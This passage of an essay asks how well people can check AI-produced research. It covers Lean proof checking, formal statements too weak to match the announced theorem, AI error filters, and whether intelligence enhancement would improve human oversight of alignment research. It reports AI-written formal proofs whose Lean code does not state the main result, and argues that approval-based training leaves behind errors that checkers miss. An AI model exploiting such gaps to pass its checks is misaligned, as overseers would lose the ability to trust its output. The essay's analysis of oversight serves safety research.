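Other errors are more fundamental. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript by Q. Tang about a conjecture in algebra. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and another OpenAI system reviewed it, but OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro then repaired the proof, and three further AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify found another one, which broke the proof.

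These examples show that a polished argument and several favourable AI reviews are weak evidence that an AI-written proof is correct. They don't establish how AI errors differ from human ones on average. Human mathematicians also get definitions slightly wrong, so measuring the difference would require comparing human and AI papers on similar problems.

People with less knowledge may be especially likely to accept a fluent answer without checking it. In *LeanSide* (2026), students worked on proofs with a tool that flagged wrong steps. One student used the "norm" of a matrix, a measure of its size, without specifying which of several norms was meant. When the tool flagged this, the student searched the web, saw an AI summary that began with yes, and read no further. After the tool flagged a problem again, the student went back to the summary and saw that it was about particular norms. Someone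 who already knew that a matrix has several norms would have had a reason to check for this the first time.

### What a proof checker takes over

A formal proof checker can remove much of this work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or an AI writes the theorem and proof in a special programming language, and the checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules, the definitions or something already proved. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians.

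Human readers often accept a step because it looks plausible or holds in a few examples, as the mathematicians in Weber's study did. Lean requires a reason for every step. It would have rejected the proof by the student who assumed that n was a multiple of 3, because the theorem assumes only that n² is. It also checks every part of a proof equally thoroughly, however long the proof is.

Until recently, formalizing a proof took too much work for everyday use. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and has about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

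Anthropic's proof is 13 million lines long, too many for a person to usefully read, but someone still has to run the software that checks it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to do this. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug of a kind that can let a false proof through. Software engineers can solve these problems without knowing any number theory.

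### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean can't tell whether the theorem it has checked is the one that the paper announces. Xena gives a short example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, written as follows:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as properly written, although nobody can prove it.

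The author would at least notice this mistake after failing to find a proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone wrote Fermat's Last Theorem for n = 3 only, the statement would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof even if the paper's title referred to the full theorem. A reader would have to compare the Lean statement with the full theorem to notice the error.

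In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who assumed that a paper's main result had been checked because it came with Lean code would be wrong about 13% of the time.

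Comparing the statements is easy when the formal one is two lines long, but harder when it depends on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement relies on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions in the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have left a real group off the list, making the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

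AI translation can also hide people's mistakes. In the study of students using LeanSide, the AI that translated their steps into formal language sometimes corrected a slip without telling them, and the checker then approved the corrected version. For example, a student might have left out a transpose, the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Students caught some of these slips when the tool translated the approved step back into ordinary language and they saw that it differed from what they had written. Noticing the difference takes careful reading but little expertise, so translating back might be an easy safeguard for other kinds of AI translation.

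The same thing can happen to a whole proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down. It shows that the two versions don't correspond. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem if the formal statement is right, but it doesn't show that the written argument is correct. Someone still has to check the written argument, because that is the one people will read, teach and reuse.

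### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI approached a group of five experts before publishing its proof about Yang–Mills theory. A computer had already checked every step. The theory describes the particles that carry forces such as the strong nuclear force, and the proof establishes that a quantum version of the theory exists mathematically. David Gross of the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) chaired the group, according to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*.

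In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. They relied on Lean to check the logic. In a later statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

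The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test of its result was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

An intelligent outsider would probably have missed this weakness. Everything in the formal theorem was true and Lean had accepted the proof, but something was missing. Noticing the gap requires knowing which properties distinguish Yang–Mills theory from other theories that might satisfy the same formal statement. Writing a stronger test takes that knowledge and probably a good deal of reasoning. All five members had plenty of both, so the case can't show how much the knowledge and the reasoning each contributed.

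The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work that the construction relies on. A proof checker can't detect this, because it checks only whether the logic is valid. The reader has to know the earlier papers well enough to recognise their methods in a new proof. The five committee members were experts on this subject, whereas most of the *BMJ* reviewers were working outside their specialities and often missed errors about earlier research.

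Proof checkers seem to make knowledge of the field more important to the work left to people, because they do much of the line-by-line reasoning, in which fluid intelligence and working memory might have helped most. In the Isabelle experiment, the AI's persistent errors were mostly in definitions and assumptions. A proof checker can catch some of these, because a proof that relies on a wrong definition may fail. But if the main statement contains a wrong definition and can still be proved, only a reader who knows what the statement should mean will notice.

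Few other fields have anything like Lean. A program can confirm that a clinical trial's averages were calculated correctly, but it can't prove that the hospital assigned patients to treatments at random. For most AI-written research, people still have to check both the reasoning and whether the question is the right one.

### Judging errors that an AI has found

AI can also search for errors and leave people to judge what it finds. OSVerify works this way. One part reads the whole argument and then smaller and smaller pieces of it, listing everything that might be wrong. A second part checks each suspected error separately to determine whether it is real and whether it invalidates the proof.

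Nie and colleagues separated these tasks because they expected judging a specific error to be easier than finding one. They tested this on an AI model with solutions to research-level mathematics problems. The area under the curve was 0.68 (a d′ of about 0.7) when the model judged whole solutions, and 0.90 (a d′ of about 1.8) when it judged one suspected error at a time. People might gain more or less than the model did, but something similar happened with chest X-rays, where medical students did no better than chance until a red star showed them where to look.

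People seem able to reject at least some of an AI's false objections. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes two mathematically trained experts who reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI-written proofs. They saw each proof with the judge's explanation of the error, and they confirmed 26 of the errors and rejected three. In the three they rejected, the judge had faulted a proof for omitting a case that a longer human proof covered but the statement being proved didn't require. The experts could settle this by reading the statement carefully. The exercise didn't measure how many errors the judge had missed.

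Such a filter could save experts a lot of reading. Nie and colleagues give a formula for how many solutions a person has to read, on average, for each correct one found:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − R) / (p(1 − F))

Here p is the share of solutions that are correct, R is the share of wrong solutions that the filter rejects, and F is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. If one solution in 20 is correct, an expert without a filter reads 20 for each correct one. In the tests on research-level problems, a weak AI model that voted repeatedly on each whole solution rejected 36% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones, so the expert would read about 14. OSVerify, using the same model, rejected 58% of the wrong solutions and the same 5% of the correct ones, so the expert would read about 9. A better human reader would have to read just as many solutions, but might read each one faster or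 make fewer mistakes.

AI also finds some errors that people miss. An AI system called OSVerify found a mistake in an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture that human reviewers had missed, as had other AI systems in 12 rounds of review. As AI gets better at finding possible errors, the scarce human skill may become judging whether those errors are real.

That would make resistance to wrong advice more important. A referee who receives a list of 20 suspected errors, most of them false, is in much the same position as the readers who saw false aneurysms on brain scans. The inexperienced readers changed their minds most often, so an editor who gives AI-generated objections to beginners may reject good papers.

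## How much a few standard deviations of intelligence would improve checking

Several writers who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone want to use biology to make the people who check AI more intelligent. Their main concern is research on alignment, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines as ensuring that AI systems reliably do what humans want. AI already does some of this research, and companies may eventually leave most of it to AI. People would then have to judge whether an AI's plan for making its successor safe would work.

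### The proposal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case on If Anyone Builds It, the website of their book about the dangers of AI. Their page *Why would making humans smarter help?* has the fullest version. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure that they knew how to turn lead into gold. Knowing how to do something should feel different from merely thinking you know, but the alchemists couldn't tell the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people working on alignment can't either, and that nobody can therefore tell whether an AI's proposal is safe.

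They hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, on the same site, adds that such people might recognise their own blind spots. Neither page gives the gain in standard deviations.

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen aims to produce many people with intelligence 7 SD above the mean (an IQ of 205). If intelligence follows a bell curve that far out, about one person in a trillion would reach this level naturally, so probably nobody ever has. He chose this target because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that people alive today can't solve in the few decades available.

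The methods he describes would add less than that. He puts the optimistic limit for editing genes in adult brains at 2 or 3 SD, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. He prefers changing the genome before birth. Existing genetic scores explain more than a ninth of the variance in IQ, so they correlate at least 0.33 with it. Raising someone's genetic score by 10 SD should therefore raise their IQ by about 3.3 SD, or 50 points. This calculation assumes that the genes cause the differences in IQ and that their effects keep adding up at scores far beyond those of any genome that has ever existed.

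A gain of 3 SD is therefore optimistic for adults and roughly what the genetic calculation gives for children. It would raise an average person's IQ to 145. To reach 7 SD above the mean, someone would have to start at 4 SD, a level that about one person in 30,000 reaches.

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives Benson-Tilsen's reasons for thinking that intelligence is what's missing. (He writes under that name.) Researchers can normally let experiments correct their mistakes, but a failed attempt to align a superhuman AI might leave nobody to try again. They would have to get it right by understanding the problem in advance. To the objection that the world needs better judgement more than higher IQs, he replies that judgement is itself a difficult mental task. He also asks whether making people less intelligent would reduce the danger. If it wouldn't, and today's level is unlikely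 to be the best possible one, then more intelligence should help. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

### Critics who would rather change the task

Some critics object that enhancement would take too long. A reader's reply to *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today wouldn't be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Benson-Tilsen answers in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that there is a substantial chance of having enough time, and that other methods, such as brain implants, could in theory be faster. Yudkowsky and Soares largely accept the objection and say the plan would require halting AI development for years or decades.

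*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, best states the view that better judges wouldn't be enough. It raises concerns about research tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what tests on a weak AI show about a much stronger one, or combining evidence from many studies that share assumptions.

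Suppose ten papers all conclude that a new AI is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being misleading. If these chances were independent, the chance that all ten are misleading would be about six in a million. But if they all rely on the same theory of how AI behaves, and that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. Rechecking each paper for internal mistakes wouldn't reduce that 10%.

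Bowkis and colleagues consider selecting and training judges more carefully, but expect this won't be enough because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They would rather break hard questions into easier ones, or train AI on tasks people can check and test whether the skill carries over to tasks they can't. They think both approaches still have serious unsolved problems. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human AI complementarity a goal for amplified oversight*, describe a related programme of using AI to help people check AI.

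An advocate of enhancing intelligence could accept nearly everything Bowkis and colleagues say about the limits of human judgement and conclude that we should reduce those limits. They discuss people as they are now, so the disagreement is mostly about whether it's easier to improve the judges or the questions they're asked. That depends partly on how much better more intelligent people would be at checking.

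### An estimate

Reviewers in the *BMJ* experiment caught 2.58 of nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. Suppose that a reviewer's intelligence rises by 3 SD and their false-alarm rate stays the same. Their new chance of catching a major error is

Φ(−0.56 + 3βs)

Φ is the inverse of z. It converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion, and Φ(−0.56) is 29%. β is the number of SDs by which checking skill rises for each extra SD of intelligence, and s is the spread of skill among reviewers, in the same units as d′. If s is small, even a reviewer who overtook most of the others would catch few more errors.

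| Spread of skill (s) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 37% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 46% | 57% |
| 1 | 40% | 63% | 83% |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. About half the variance in the *BMJ* reviewers' scores seemed to reflect real differences between them, which gives an s of slightly under 0.5. A β of 0.3 is close to the revised correlation between intelligence and job performance, and to the correlation between working memory and finding delocalized errors in code. On these assumptions, 3 SD of extra intelligence would raise the hit rate from 29% to 46%, a large improvement, but the reviewer would still miss more than half of the major errors.

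With a β of 0.3, gaining 3 SD of intelligence would raise checking skill by 0.9 SD. That would make an average reviewer better than about 82% of present reviewers, so nearly one in five is already that good. An editor could find them by testing reviewers on papers with seeded errors, using several papers per person because a score on one is about half luck. The test would identify good reviewers whether their skill came from intelligence, knowledge or effort. But advocates of enhancement want reviewers better than any alive today, and testing couldn't produce them.

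The *BMJ*'s home training package raised the hit rate on the next paper to 35%, compared with 24% in the control group. That is a gain of about 0.33 in the formula's units, as much as 3 SD of intelligence would add if β were 0.22. Part of the gain may have come from reviewers being more willing to object, and it had shrunk six months later, but the training is available to anyone now.

### More reviewers instead

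If two ordinary reviewers each miss 71% of errors, and err independently, together they would catch 1 − 0.71², or 50%. Three would catch 64%. Either group would catch more than the single enhanced reviewer, who would catch 46%.

Adding reviewers helps less in practice because reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that three of the nine errors are easy, with a 66% chance of being caught, and six are hard, with a 10% chance. The average reviewer still finds 2.58 errors, but two reviewers catch 42% of them instead of 49%, and three catch 50% instead of 64%. Reaching 64% would take six reviewers, because the extra ones mostly find the easy errors again. The uneven difficulty also reduces the benefit of enhancement from 46% to about 40%. Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to share biases as well, and no number of additional reviewers with the same bias would correct it.

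More reviewers also raise more false alarms. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly challenges 5% of correct items, together they challenge about 14%. Part of their advantage therefore comes from a lower threshold for objecting, as with Anna in the earlier example. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a single ordinary reviewer who lowered their threshold enough to challenge 14% of correct items would catch about 51% of the errors. The enhanced reviewer would catch about 68% at the same false alarm rate, slightly more than the three ordinary reviewers together.

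Whether three reviewers or the enhanced reviewer is better therefore depends on how long it takes to deal with objections. If an author can settle a false objection in five minutes, hiring three reviewers is a good way to find more errors, but the enhanced reviewer is worth more if each objection takes an expert a week, as it might with a long proof.

The number of reviewers matters most when there is too much to read. If AI produced 50,000 papers a year and 100 reviewers could each read 50 of them, they would read a tenth of the papers and catch 2.9% of all the major errors. Enhancing all the reviewers' intelligence would raise this to 4.6%, and doubling their number would raise it to 5.7%. More intelligent reviewers might also read faster, which would change the comparison. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having AI condense a body of research into a few new studies that capture most of its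 findings, so that people have less to check.

Better tools might also improve checking more than 3 SD of intelligence would. When OSVerify's model judged one suspected error at a time instead of a whole solution, its d′ rose by about 1.1. At a β of 0.3, 3 SD of intelligence raises the enhanced reviewer's d′ by 0.45. People would gain more than that if narrower questions helped them even half as much as they helped the model, but someone or something would still have to find the suspected errors.

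### Three standard deviations of working memory

The code review experiment gives a more concrete estimate, though only for working memory and not for intelligence as a whole. Each extra point on the memory test was associated with finding 0.0865 more of the six delocalized errors. Three SDs are about 21 points, so the regression implies that a reviewer three SDs above the mean would find 3.9 of the six errors (65%), compared with 2.1 (35%) for the average reviewer.

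The gain looks smaller across all 22 errors, because memory had no visible effect on the 16 localized ones. The number detected would rise from 8.4 to about 10.2, or from 38% to 47%.

However, this calculation goes beyond the test's range. Someone 3 SD above the mean would need to score about 63, but the maximum is 50. The regression predicts that someone with the maximum score would find only 0.7 more errors than someone with the mean score, so more than 60% of the estimated gain comes from scores that nobody could get.

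The scatter plot by Baum and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Nearly everyone who found many delocalized errors had a good memory score, but many people with good scores found few. This would make sense if working memory sets an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer can find, and other things, such as effort and knowledge, determine how close they get to it. Improving the working memory of a reviewer whose main problem is haste would then help very little.

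### Whether ability still helps at the top

The writer Malcolm Gladwell popularised the idea that intelligence matters only up to a point. NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011) explains that, if this were true, luck would decide which applicants above that point succeed, and an employer would gain nothing by choosing the highest scorers among them.

In *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* (2011), Arneson, Sackett and Beatty tested whether performance stops rising with ability near the top of the range. Earlier studies had found a roughly straight-line relationship between the two, but they weren't sensitive enough to detect a change there. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*, the new analysis used four large data sets. One linked the college entrance scores of more than 150,000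 students at 110 colleges to their first-year grades, and another linked aptitude scores to job performance for more than 5,000 soldiers. People with higher scores did better, and Arneson and colleagues found no level above which this stopped.

That is good evidence against a low threshold, but first-year grades and military jobs are very different from judging new research. Grades also depend on exams that resemble the entrance test, so grades and test scores could remain correlated at the top even if ability no longer mattered there for work less like an exam. The data also include few people at the level the proposal concerns. If the soldiers' scores were distributed like the general population's, only about seven soldiers would be more than 3 SD above the mean.

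*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* looked at a wider range of outcomes in 48,558 people from representative samples in the United States and the United Kingdom, and found no threshold either. A sample of that size would include about 66 people above 3 SD and one or two above 4 SD.

The long-term Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth includes people of higher ability because it deliberately recruited them. Kell and Wai used its patent rates to argue against the threshold idea. The top group, at least 3.7 SD above the mean, held patents three times as often as the group whose cutoff was the top 1%.

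However, an extraordinary score at 12 can change how people treat a child. It may bring special courses, ambitious friends and a place at a better university, which would all make a patent more likely. The test measured mathematical reasoning, and people choose whether to enter fields where patents are common. The study is therefore good evidence that people with exceptional scores go on to achieve more, but weaker evidence that the ability alone causes it.

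### Beyond anyone tested

A researcher with an IQ of 130 who gained 3 SD would reach 175. If the bell curve holds that far out, a few thousand living people are at that level, but nobody has measured how well they check research. There is nobody to measure at 7 SD. The estimates above assume that the relation found among ordinary reviewers stays linear at these levels.

The correlation between intelligence and error detection among today's reviewers may not show how much a few more standard deviations of intelligence would improve checking. If a reader has to keep six facts in mind at once to see a particular flaw, and the best reviewers can manage only five, nobody finds the flaw and working memory has no correlation with finding it. A small improvement in the best reviewers' working memory would then let them find it every time. If seeing the flaw instead takes three facts and familiarity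 with one obscure experiment, working memory would correlate with finding it as long as some reviewers struggled to hold three facts. Once everyone could, more memory would add nothing. Today's data could look much the same in both cases if most other errors were ordinary.

The IQ scale is also a problem, because scores describe how rare a performance is rather than how much ability it takes. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 160 to 175 are both one SD, but they don't necessarily add the same amount of ability, as two steps of ten kilograms would add the same weight.

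Correlations also come from comparing different people, and more intelligent people have often had better schooling and are often more interested in ideas. Enhancing an adult's intelligence wouldn't provide either, so β could be smaller than the correlation suggests. It could be close to zero if the treatment raised test scores without raising the underlying ability. *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* similarly says that a key difficulty with methods that aim for small gains is having good reason to think they increase general intelligence at all.

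### Why alignment research might be an exception

The best argument for enhancement is that ability may matter much more in alignment research than in refereeing clinical trials. In Libby and Luft's model of auditors, ability helps most when a task is unstructured and the learning environment is poor. Bowkis and colleagues describe alignment research in almost the same terms. Many of its judgements have no agreed criteria, and nobody can safely release a dangerous AI to find out whether a judgement was right. A β of 0.5 or more would be plausible for such work.

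This applies to only part of alignment research. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs from what he calls conceptual alignment research, which they can't evaluate that way. In a reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, he adds that much of the field resembles ordinary science, where human evaluation has a decent record.

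AI already does well on some of the measurable work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce failures, such as deception, that existing benchmarks can score. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop one and couldn't revise it after seeing results. Because benchmark scores determined which methods worked, a more intelligent judge would have had little to add, except in deciding whether the benchmarks measure the right thing. The case for enhancing intelligence is strongest for conceptual judgements like that one.

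More intelligent people would also learn the field faster, which could matter more than any immediate improvement in checking. Among the soldiers discussed earlier, intelligence had a total effect of 0.38 on performance but a direct effect of only 0.06. With these figures and s at 0.5, the formula gives a 32% chance of catching an error straight after a 3 SD gain in intelligence and about 50% after years of learning.

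Alignment research is a young field that draws on computer science, mathematics and philosophy, so few people have had time to master all three. Someone who could learn each subject in a year instead of four might be the first to notice that a proof in one relies on a false assumption from another. An enhanced adult could start studying immediately but would still need years to learn the subjects.

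### What intelligence can't supply by itself

Learning quickly helps a reviewer only if there are past cases to learn from. An auditor can study thousands of known errors, and a radiologist can find out from a better scan where the nodule was. Nobody has yet aligned an AI much more capable than people, so there is no collection of successes and failures to study. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test their methods only on AI weaker than people, where mistakes are often easy to spot. Even a highly intelligent reviewer who has seen only those mistakes may not know what less obvious ones look like.

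Poor feedback hinders able people too. In the experiment with cancerous blood cells, object recognition ability predicted accuracy better among people who got more feedback, which seems to contradict Libby and Luft's model. The finding and the model are compatible if able people are better at learning from a little evidence but nobody can learn from none. If so, the benefit of enhancement depends on whether alignment research provides some evidence or hardly any.

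The history of physics offers examples for both sides. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, an invisible medium supposed to carry light. These physicists included some of the ablest people of their time, yet they gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein to make the opposite point, because he worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. But he did have some evidence, and physicists accepted the theory after observations had supported it. Their example of alchemy is also a problem for their argument, since Isaac Newton spent decades on it.

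We can't tell from a few geniuses how often exceptional intelligence protects people from convincing mistakes, because people remember the ideas that worked. For every Einstein, there may have been several equally able people who were just as sure of a theory that turned out to be wrong.

AI could also adapt to better judges. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves those they don't. If this lowered an ordinary reviewer's chance of catching a remaining error to 10%, a gain of 3 SD in intelligence would raise that chance to 20%, with β at 0.3 and s at 0.5. But if enhanced people then supplied the approval used in training, the remaining errors would increasingly be ones they missed too. It might be better to keep some of the best checkers out of training, so that the AI doesn't learn what gets past them.

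Researchers could estimate β more precisely without enhancing anyone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI and methods of oversight on research problems that people have solved since the AI's training data ended, because the right answers are known. To test human checkers on the same material, researchers could plant conceptual errors in it, measure the checkers' reasoning and knowledge of the field, and include as many people as possible from the very top of the range of intelligence. A β of 0.1 among them would make enhancement look like a poor way to improve checking, and a β of 0.6 would make it look much better, though neither result would show what happens at 7 SD.
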